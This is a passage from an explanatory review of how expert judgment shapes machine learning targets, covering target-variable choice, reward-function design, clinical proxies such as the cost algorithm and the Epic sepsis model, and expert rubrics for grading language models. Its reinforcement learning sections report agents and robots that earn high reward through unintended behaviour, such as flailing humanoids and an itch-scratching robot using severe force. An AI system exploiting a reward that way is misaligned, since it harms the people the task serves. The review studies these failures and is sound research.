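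Gennatas and colleagues then removed rules for which the clinicians' judgments differed strongly from the data. The remaining rules predicted deaths better in patients outside the training data, and the model needed fewer training cases. This evidence is independent because the clinicians had neither caused nor graded the deaths.

The Leeds study used clinicians' numbers in place of data, whereas this one took its numbers from data and used clinicians' knowledge to decide where to look for mistakes, much as happens when clinicians review a model over several rounds. But a disagreement does not show which side is wrong. If all fifteen clinicians had believed that sepsis always causes fever, they would have rated patients without fever as safe, and removing the rules they disputed would have deleted a correct warning. The filter improved results on new patients overall but may still have been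 wrong about some rules, so a careful team would investigate a disputed rule before discarding it.

The clinicians in this study also worked with an objective the researchers had already fixed, which was to predict death in hospital. They could improve the inputs to the prediction, but the researchers did not ask them whether this was the right outcome to predict.

### Choosing a target variable

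Guo and colleagues studied that earlier choice by asking 48 university students to choose a target variable. The students were in science and technical subjects, and all had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. In one task, each participant played a data scientist at a university who wanted to find students with mental health problems during the COVID-19 pandemic and offer them therapy. In the other, the aim was to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring.

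The data had no column for either one. Participants instead had ten yes-or-no survey answers, which in the first task included "Frequently feel worried about mental health" and "Frequently washing hands". They could use one answer as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets (10 single answers and 45 pairs). Whenever they picked a target, the software immediately trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model correctly identified.

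Each participant did both tasks, with a different version of the software each time, so 24 people used each of the four versions. The first version gave no recommendations. The second ranked all the targets by the model's sensitivity. The third ranked them by relevance, which the software estimated from how similar in meaning each target's wording was to the stated goal. The fourth showed both figures and listed first the targets that no other target beat on both.

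People who used the basic version typically began with relevant targets and then drifted towards ones that gave the model a better score. People who could see a relevance estimate also looked for better scores, but they seldom went below a certain level of relevance. The table gives differences in the relevance of final choices as Hedges' g, the number of standard deviations between two group averages. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

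| Versions compared | By the software's relevance score | By participants' own relevance judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures, against no recommendations | 1.16 | 0.75 (p = 0.066) |
| Both figures, against sensitivity only | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Relevance order, against sensitivity order | 1.33 | 0.78 |

The last column is the fairer measure because it uses a relevance scale built from the participants' own judgments. Guo and colleagues had them compare pairs of targets before they chose, and built the scale from their answers. Two of the versions displayed the software's relevance score, so choices made with those versions were bound to look good by that score. On the participants' scale, the effects were roughly a third to two fifths smaller but still fairly large, although the comparison with the basic version no longer reached the usual threshold for significance.

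More relevant targets came with lower measured performance. Sensitivity was lower among people who saw both figures than among those who saw only sensitivity (g = 1.13). Part of this gap may not reflect a real difference in how predictable the targets were. Joining two answers with "or" makes more students count as positive, and a model with a fixed cut-off tends to catch a larger share of positives when positives are common. Some of the drift may therefore have been towards broad targets that only looked easier to predict.

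The participants did not notice the drift. Whichever version they used, they rated their final choice as moderately relevant and said they had given similar importance to relevance and performance. They were no less satisfied or confident when they had chosen less relevant targets, so asking them whether they were happy with the target would not have revealed the drift.

We can infer little from the size of these effects about how large the drift would be in a real project, because Guo and colleagues deliberately picked outcomes for which relevance and performance conflicted. For the academic task, they reused the mental health data under new labels and gave the most relevant label to the outcome that was hardest to predict. The experiment shows how people handle a sharp conflict but doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise.

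The participants were not professionals either. They knew student life in the pandemic first-hand, and 33 of them had applied machine learning to a real problem, but none would be affected by the result. Guo and colleagues think domain experts might be less impressed by performance scores because they have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful. They also think experts might find an automatic relevance score uninformative. Both guesses are reasonable, but the study did not test them. In an earlier version of the study, with 20 participants, recommending targets by performance also led people to choose less relevant ones.

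Showing people both figures had a drawback: they examined only 8.5 different targets on average, compared with 14.8 for those who saw no recommendations and 20 for those who saw the relevance order. Eighteen participants said that the software's rankings or ratings had biased their selections. One found the target he wanted only on the fifth page of a list sorted by sensitivity and said that a less patient person would have missed it. If a team's software ranks the candidates, the experts should write down their own favourites before they see the ranking.

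### Writing a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns whichever behaviour earns the most total reward. Developers define that reward with a reward function, which they mostly write by trial and error. They draft a function, train an agent with it, watch the agent and adjust the function. All eight research teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) worked this way, as did 92% of the 24 specialists whom Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

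Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people choose rewards for an agent. Most were doctoral or master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal was to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had to assign a reward to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

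The researchers told these participants the goal, so unlike the hospital teams, they had no doubt about it. They could have encoded it directly by giving the agent 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could have learned from that. Yet 97% of them added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 participants submitted reward functions that encoded the task correctly, but only 14 did when the food and water were as far apart as possible.

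The usual cause was a misunderstanding about what a reward function does. Most participants (83%) decided how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One of them chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Each number looks sensible, and being neither hungry nor thirsty earns the most. But the agent maximises the total over 200 steps, and it can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking while it stays hungry. If the food is nine steps away, a trip to eat gains the agent roughly 3 points on average compared with staying put. But the agent also loses about 8 points, because it is likely to become thirsty on the way or at the food and then loses points on every step back. The best policy is therefore never to eat. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time.

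This experiment also supports an assumption behind inverse reward design, the method that treats a written reward as evidence about the situations its designer had in mind. Many participants wrote rewards that were right for the easy layouts but wrong for the hard ones, so a developer who tested only an easy layout would have found no problem.

Trial and error created a second problem, because a reward function's ranking depended on the training settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. They then changed one training setting, such as how quickly the agent learned or how much it valued later rewards, and ranked the functions again. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a function that ranked first under one setting was hardly more likely than any other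 to rank first under another. When a clinician watches a trained agent and asks for a change to its reward, she may be reacting partly to the training settings.

The participants also made this mistake. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person discarded a function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. The measure is a little harsh because it ignores which algorithm each participant had chosen, and a reward that suits one's own algorithm is only a mistake if the algorithm later changes. The study also used a single simple game in one-hour sessions. A harder task would give people more ways to make errors, though professionals would have more time to find them.

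Dawes's advice about weights does not carry over to this setting. The participants were given the right four situations, and many knew which was best and which was worst, but whether the agent ate depended on the exact numbers. A poor weight in a reward can make a useless behaviour the highest-scoring one, which the agent will then learn in training, whereas a poor weight in a prediction changes the order of a few cases.

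#### Comparing behaviour instead of setting weights

An expert who can't supply the numbers may still be able to say which of two results is better. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to use such comparisons. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, tuned the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. The eight features needed weights of very different sizes, so equal weights would not have worked.

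A domain expert, who was one of the researchers, had watched pairs of landing attempts and chosen the better one in each pair. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs along with the expert's choices. After every change of weights, the software showed them the total reward that their function gave to each attempt. Six of the eleven also saw a single score for how well the function agreed with the expert. Ignoring ties, the score is

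(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the function ranks as the expert did and Q is the number it ranks the other way. A function that matches the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6.

Agents trained on the final functions of these six people landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The people who saw the score also found the work less demanding. The result is fragile because there were so few participants. The standard error in the smaller group was 20 percentage points, the same as its average, as would happen if one function always worked and the other four never did. The difference was significant (p = 0.042) only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the score could not do harm.

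The score contained almost no new information, since the other five could have counted the matching pairs themselves. As with the relevance estimate in Guo and colleagues' experiment, people seem to have paid more attention to a quality once they saw it as a number. The choice of number is therefore important, because a score for agreement with one expert will lead people towards that expert's mistakes as readily as towards the expert's knowledge. In this experiment, the researchers measured landing on the pad, which the expert also preferred. Even with the score, practitioners needed 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 without it.

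Other recent methods also build rewards from comparisons, but their developers have not yet tested them with people. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model stand in for the stakeholder, and they call for a study with domain experts. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) offer a procedure and proofs.

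#### Judging rewards that a model has written

Experts may soon write fewer reward functions themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that reward functions written by language models typically far surpass those written by people. It compares several methods of generating reward functions with language models on simulated robots. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each one had done its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected.

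The two raters agreed well about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well about whether its behaviour was natural (0.54). Their ratings of completion correlated strongly with the official benchmark score for simple jobs such as pressing a button (0.78), but much less for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for human-shaped robots (0.26). Some of the human-shaped robots scored highly for walking or crawling while flailing about, and the raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 cases. Two raters are very few, but others would very probably also judge the flailing unnatural.

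The assistive robots are harder for a person to judge because force does not show on a video. One robot scored well on the benchmark's main reward for scratching a patient's itch, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends that developers who use a vision model to judge the robots give it the measurements that success depends on. A physiotherapist reviewing the same robot would need the force readings too.

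## Patient records: clinicians' labels and actions compared with outcomes

When people write a reward for a simulated robot, researchers can compare the result with a goal they fixed in advance. Hospitals have no such goal, but their records often describe the same patient in more than one way. A file may hold a radiologist's grade of a knee X-ray and the patient's own rating of the pain, or a doctor's order for antibiotics and a blood pressure reading from an hour earlier. If developers train a model on one measure in such a pair, researchers can use the other to check whether the training target captures what people care about.

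### How the comparison works

Suppose a model gives each patient a score R that predicts a target Y, and H is a second measure of the same construct. If the target works equally well for two groups of patients, A and B, then patients with equal scores should on average be equally ill:

E[H | R = r, A] = E[H | R = r, B]

If group B is sicker at the same score, the cause may be either the model or its target. Researchers can find out which by repeating the comparison with Y in place of H. If patients with the same score have equal Y in both groups, the model predicts its target as intended, and the mismatch is between Y and H. The check is most convincing when different people or instruments produced the two measures.

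In a related check, researchers discard everything that entered the record after a clinician first acted on a suspicion, then test whether the model can still predict the outcome. If it can't, its predictions probably depended on the clinician's actions.

### Selective labels

Both checks need an outcome for every patient, and records often lack one. The outcome may be known only for patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Its main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases them.

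In a hypothetical group of 100 emergency patients with identical records, 20 look grey and sweaty, but nobody writes this down. Doctors test only those 20 and find a blocked artery in 10. Of the 80 untested patients, 4 also have a blockage, so the true rate is 14%. A developer who leaves out the untested patients will estimate the risk at 50%, and one who counts them as healthy will estimate 10%. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal either error, because those records have the same gaps.

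One remedy is to use an outcome that appears in the records whether or not anyone ordered a test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer predicted which emergency patients would turn out to have a heart attack, then followed those whom doctors had not tested. Many of the untested patients with a high predicted risk went on to have serious heart problems or die, which suggests that doctors had not skipped these tests for good reasons invisible in the data. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients and seldom found anything. A model trained to imitate their decisions would also have tested too few high-risk patients and too many low-risk ones.

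Developers still run into this problem. In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten recent articles about clinical tools that read the free text in patient records, and judged that in three of them the tool's target did not fit the clinical goal. One tool was meant to find depression that cancer doctors were missing, but its training data labelled patients as depressed only if somebody had diagnosed them, so the missed patients were labelled as not depressed. The developers knew this and tried several substitute targets, but found none good enough for the final model. Ten articles are too few to show how common such mismatches are, and the review could easily have missed any that developers did not disclose.

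### Health costs as a proxy for need

The best-known comparison of this kind examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing attention and additional appointments. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict how much their care would cost in the following year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

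The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it predicted illness less evenly. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this difference to spending, which was $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include transport, work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate the needs of people who received less care.

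To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

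| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients who would get help was nearly twice as high with one of the three targets as with another, though all three look like reasonable alternatives when judged only on how well they found expensive or sick patients.

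#### Who chose the target

The manufacturer chose cost as the algorithm's target. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and note that it was standard across the industry. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by predicted cost when it compared ten widely used algorithms, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. The study does not report whether the manufacturer consulted any clinicians about the target, so we don't know whether doctors would have objected. A nurse whose patients skipped appointments because they could not get time off work might well have objected. If nobody asked such people, the error came from too little expert input.

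Clinicians took part later, but this made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. The programme referred patients with above-average scores to their primary care doctors, who received information from the records and considered whether to enrol them. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients in each band whom the new illness model predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on things the doctors did not control, such as a patient's insurance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their judgement. It suggests, however, that experts who review a system's output may fail to correct a poor target.

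#### What changing the target achieved

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then worked with the company on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They did not change the inputs or the training method.

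Part of this improvement comes from the measure used, because a target that includes health will do better on a count of illnesses. The earlier finding has broader support, since Black patients with the same score also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Clinics take blood pressure at most visits, so a reading depends less than a diagnosis on whether a doctor suspected a problem. But no outcome in the study shows whether the extra care would help the newly selected patients more than those they replaced. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and the new target relies on the same assumption.

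Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) worked with dozens of organisations and reported in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that the most common source of bias they had found was a mismatch between what an algorithm should predict (its ideal target) and what it actually predicts. In their worked example, a team leader calls an algorithm a "risk engine" and is puzzled when asked which variable it predicts. The answer is in the developer's promotional material. The playbook recommends writing down the ideal target before looking at the data.

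### Knee pain and radiologists' grades

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), by Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, examines a target that came from medical experts, unlike cost, which was administrative. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade misses.

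Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They did not discard the radiologists' knowledge. The training penalty was

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the reported pain, the Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists had marked on the image, including the grade, and hats mark the network's predictions. The weight λ sets how much the radiologists' features count. The network therefore learned what radiologists look for, but the researchers selected the final model by how well it predicted pain.

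They tested it on 1,295 patients who had played no part in training. To see how much of the gap in pain each measure explained, they fitted

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

and checked how much the group difference b shrank once they included severity. The racial gap was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. It fell to 9.7 with the radiologists' grade and to 6.1 with the network's score.

| Gap in pain | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the model |
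|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Radiologists often disagree about these grades. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* cites inter-rater reliability figures between 0.56 and 0.80. Random disagreement should lower both the share of the racial gap in pain and the share of overall variation in pain that the grades explain, by about the same factor. The network explained 1.6 times as much of the overall variation as the grades did (16% against 10%), but 4.7 times as much of the racial gap. Random disagreement alone can't account for that difference, so the grades probably miss features that matter more for Black patients.

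The network may instead have partly recognised race and used it to predict pain. Pierson and colleagues found that it also predicted pain better than the grades within racial groups. When they retrained it without any Black patients, so that it could not learn to connect signs of being Black with pain, it still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grades. The extra gain could come from features that are rare in White patients' knees, or from recognising race.

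Later work on the same collection of X-rays gives a reason for caution. Researchers trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoids beer or refried beans, with AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes this to shortcut learning, in which a model exploits unintended patterns in the images. Pierson and colleagues looked for several shortcuts, including the hospital that took the image, and found no sign of them. But they could not identify the features their network used, so nobody can check a knee for those features.

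If the result holds, it could affect treatment. Among Black patients, the share of knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis, the usual candidates for surgery, would rise from 11% to 22% under the network's measure. The study does not show that surgery would relieve those patients' pain. Developers still train networks to reproduce radiologists' grades and describe the scale as the gold standard. Like Goldberg's formulas, such a network can grade more consistently but still misses whatever the scale leaves out.

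Slides on the National Academies website present the cost algorithm and the knee model together, with the line "Choice of label dictates outcome". In both cases, the better target reflected the patient's condition more directly. But people differ in how they describe pain, and a target built on patients' reports would disadvantage a group that tends to report less of it.

### Orders and timing as signs of suspicion

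Clinicians also influence a model through its inputs. The record of a blood test contains the result and also shows that a doctor thought the test worth doing. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) separated these two kinds of information using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether doctors had ordered the test at all was associated with three-year survival. In 118 of the 174 tests for which the researchers could compare timing with results, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A blood count ordered at 3 a.m. often means that someone was worried about the patient, whereas one ordered at 9 a.m. may be routine.

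The time of a blood test order reflects both the hospital's workflow and the doctor's expertise. A doctor who orders a test at three in the morning is often right to be worried about the patient, so a model that uses the time of the order may predict deaths well. But the doctor would learn little from the model, and it could fail if the hospital moved its routine blood tests to the night shift.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could predict patients' outcomes from clinicians' actions, without test results or vital signs. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* used data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. The models had only demographic data, information available at admission and the first day's charges, which show what staff ordered. They reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30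 days. Published models with access to full medical records had done about as well.

A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model captures information beyond what clinicians have already noticed. The other models may still have used patients' physiology, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose their figures as a baseline for other models to beat.

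### The Epic Sepsis Model

The same problem arose in one of the most widely used clinical alerts in the United States, a sepsis model included in Epic's medical records software. Epic's software serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model gave hospital patients a new risk score every 20 minutes.

The model's target came from clinicians' actions. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the model's developers dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could learn to recognise patients whom doctors were already treating.

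Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked Epic's sepsis model against formal sepsis criteria in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. In 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model would have flagged 18% of stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated with antibiotics in time by clinicians, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

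Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then separated the model's predictions by when it made them, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate blood tests as signs that clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

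| Predictions included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random. A hospital committee had chosen the alert threshold from a range Epic recommended, but no threshold would have made these early scores useful.

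Some of the decline has causes other than copying clinicians. The model has less information early in a stay. The scoring method may also have lowered its measured performance, because Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it reached before the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the stays without sepsis lasted more than 86 hours, so the stays without sepsis had far more time to reach a high score by chance.

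A second, simpler model helps to separate these explanations. Kamran and colleagues built it using vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no doctors' orders. When they removed predictions made after treatment began, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The 0.06 difference is a rough estimate of how much more the Epic model depended on clinicians' suspicions. Neither model was useful before treatment, so a target free of doctors' orders would not have been enough to produce a good early warning.

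Both studies come from one medical centre and cover the original version of the model. In 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised it. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the role of antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Two county emergency departments were still using the original version throughout 2023.

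After launch, an alert also changes the records that researchers use to evaluate it. At the children's emergency departments studied in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a high score triggers an alert that interrupts a nurse and prompts clinicians to gather for a "sepsis huddle". If they treat the child early enough to prevent organ failure, the child may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the correct warning would then count as a false alarm.

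### Asthma and pneumonia

In the cases so far, clinicians' judgements and actions were part of the problem. The standard example of clinicians finding the problem instead is a 1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts what happened.

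The most accurate model for predicting death from pneumonia was a neural network, whose reasoning nobody could inspect. A model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors could explain that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it.

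The pattern was real, but the target was wrong for the decision. The model predicted

P(death | patient's condition, usual treatment)

and the hospital needed

P(death | patient's condition, treatment at home)

Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under intensive care and that 15% would die at home. The records contain only the 5% rate, a selective label, because doctors sent almost none of these patients home.

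Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that people can read and edit. It adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of factors

The new model also learned to treat asthma as protective, and it gave similarly low risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Each f can be drawn as a graph, so a doctor can spot these effects, and developers can then correct the graph for asthma without changing the others.

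Such a correction would look like a mistake in ordinary testing. If an expert raises the predicted risk of death for asthma patients from 5% to 15%, the model will fit the held-out records less well, because 5% of the asthma patients in those records died. Developers who accept only changes that improve measured accuracy would reject the correction, even though expert review is most valuable when the data systematically misrepresent the decision.

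Experts can also explain away a true finding. A doctor who believes that Black patients' extra knee pain comes from stress could lead developers to ignore a real defect in the grading scale. The asthma explanation is stronger because it implies that asthma patients entered intensive care sooner or more often, which developers can check. They can look for a similar implication whenever an expert asks for a change that lowers measured accuracy.

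### When the outcome is also mismeasured

All these comparisons depend on the second measure, and records can't show that it is correct. If it shares the target's flaw, the comparison can understate the flaw or miss it. Suppose Black patients have two more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, but doctors have diagnosed only one of them. An audit that counts diagnoses will find half of the real gap. If doctors had diagnosed neither, it would find no gap. The count of chronic conditions that revealed the cost algorithm's bias probably has some of this weakness, since people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. In that case, the true disparity was larger than the study reported.

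The sepsis studies have a similar limitation. Kamran and colleagues identified sepsis partly through a surveillance definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which, like Sepsis-3, relies on clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. So although records can show that an alert came after doctors had acted, they can't fully identify the patients whom both the doctors and the alert missed.

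Sometimes the records don't include the outcome that matters. Another tool that Kernahan and colleagues examined was meant to match patients who had lower back pain with the best treatment. Its developers had data on where clinicians had referred patients, but not on whether the patients got better. They trained the model on the referrals and acknowledged this limitation in their article, but the abstract described the model as "suggesting optimal treatments". Following up with patients would have required a new study.

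Better labels may also be possible but take too long to produce. The third tool was supposed to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria for urgency. Many of the past decisions in its training data did not follow those criteria, but the developers judged that relabelling the records by hand would take too long. They kept the old labels because the tool could still save time, although the hospital would then be making the same questionable decisions faster. In a few days, specialists could have relabelled several hundred referrals to use as a test set and shown how often the old decisions broke the criteria.

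## Agreement studies: experts who grade language models and write their rubrics

Hospital records often show what eventually happened to a patient, but the developers of a language model rarely learn what someone who wrote to it about suicide did next. They instead ask experts to judge the model's answers, and use those judgements both to train the model and to test it.

### From an expert's judgement to a reward

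The older method uses comparisons. An expert reads two answers to the same message and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a number r so that

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

They then train the language model to write answers with a high r. If experts prefer A in two thirds of such comparisons, the gap between r(A) and r(B) is about 0.69. The gap is the same whether every expert wavers between the two answers or two thirds firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

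Rubrics record more of the experts' reasons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes them as a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own list of criteria with weights wⱼ. Another language model, the judge, reads an answer and marks each criterion cⱼ as 1 (met) or 0 (not met). The reward is

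r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The model in training wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The training algorithm then made the answers that scored above their average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

The table applies the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used to an invented rubric for a message about crushing chest pain.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
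| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks about family history | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids false reassurance | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Training would reward these answers equally, though the second could kill the user. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which gave the best results overall.

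### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Both methods work best when experts mostly agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree in mental health. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user says he is drinking far more than he ever did, while another mentions only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers.

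Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other answers. The table gives each factor's single-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the raters or error. By a common convention, a reliability below 0.40 is poor.

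| Factor | Reliability | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
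| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging the three raters' scores raised reliability, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56. These figures are low partly because most answers scored near 4, and when answers are similarly good, ordinary differences of opinion account for more of the variation.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist and found three clinical outlooks. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was lenient if it could not. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement would not remove it.

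Some of their numbers fit this account poorly. The rubric defines a harm score of 5 as no foreseeable harm, but in the article's discussion the researchers treat higher scores as more harm. They therefore take C to have thought the answers the most dangerous, as part of a coherent strict outlook, when by the rubric's definition C thought them the safest. The rubric's direction is more plausible, because otherwise C's average severity score of 4.73 would mean that the typical answer came close to getting someone killed. If one of the raters read the scale backwards, part of the disagreement about harm is error.

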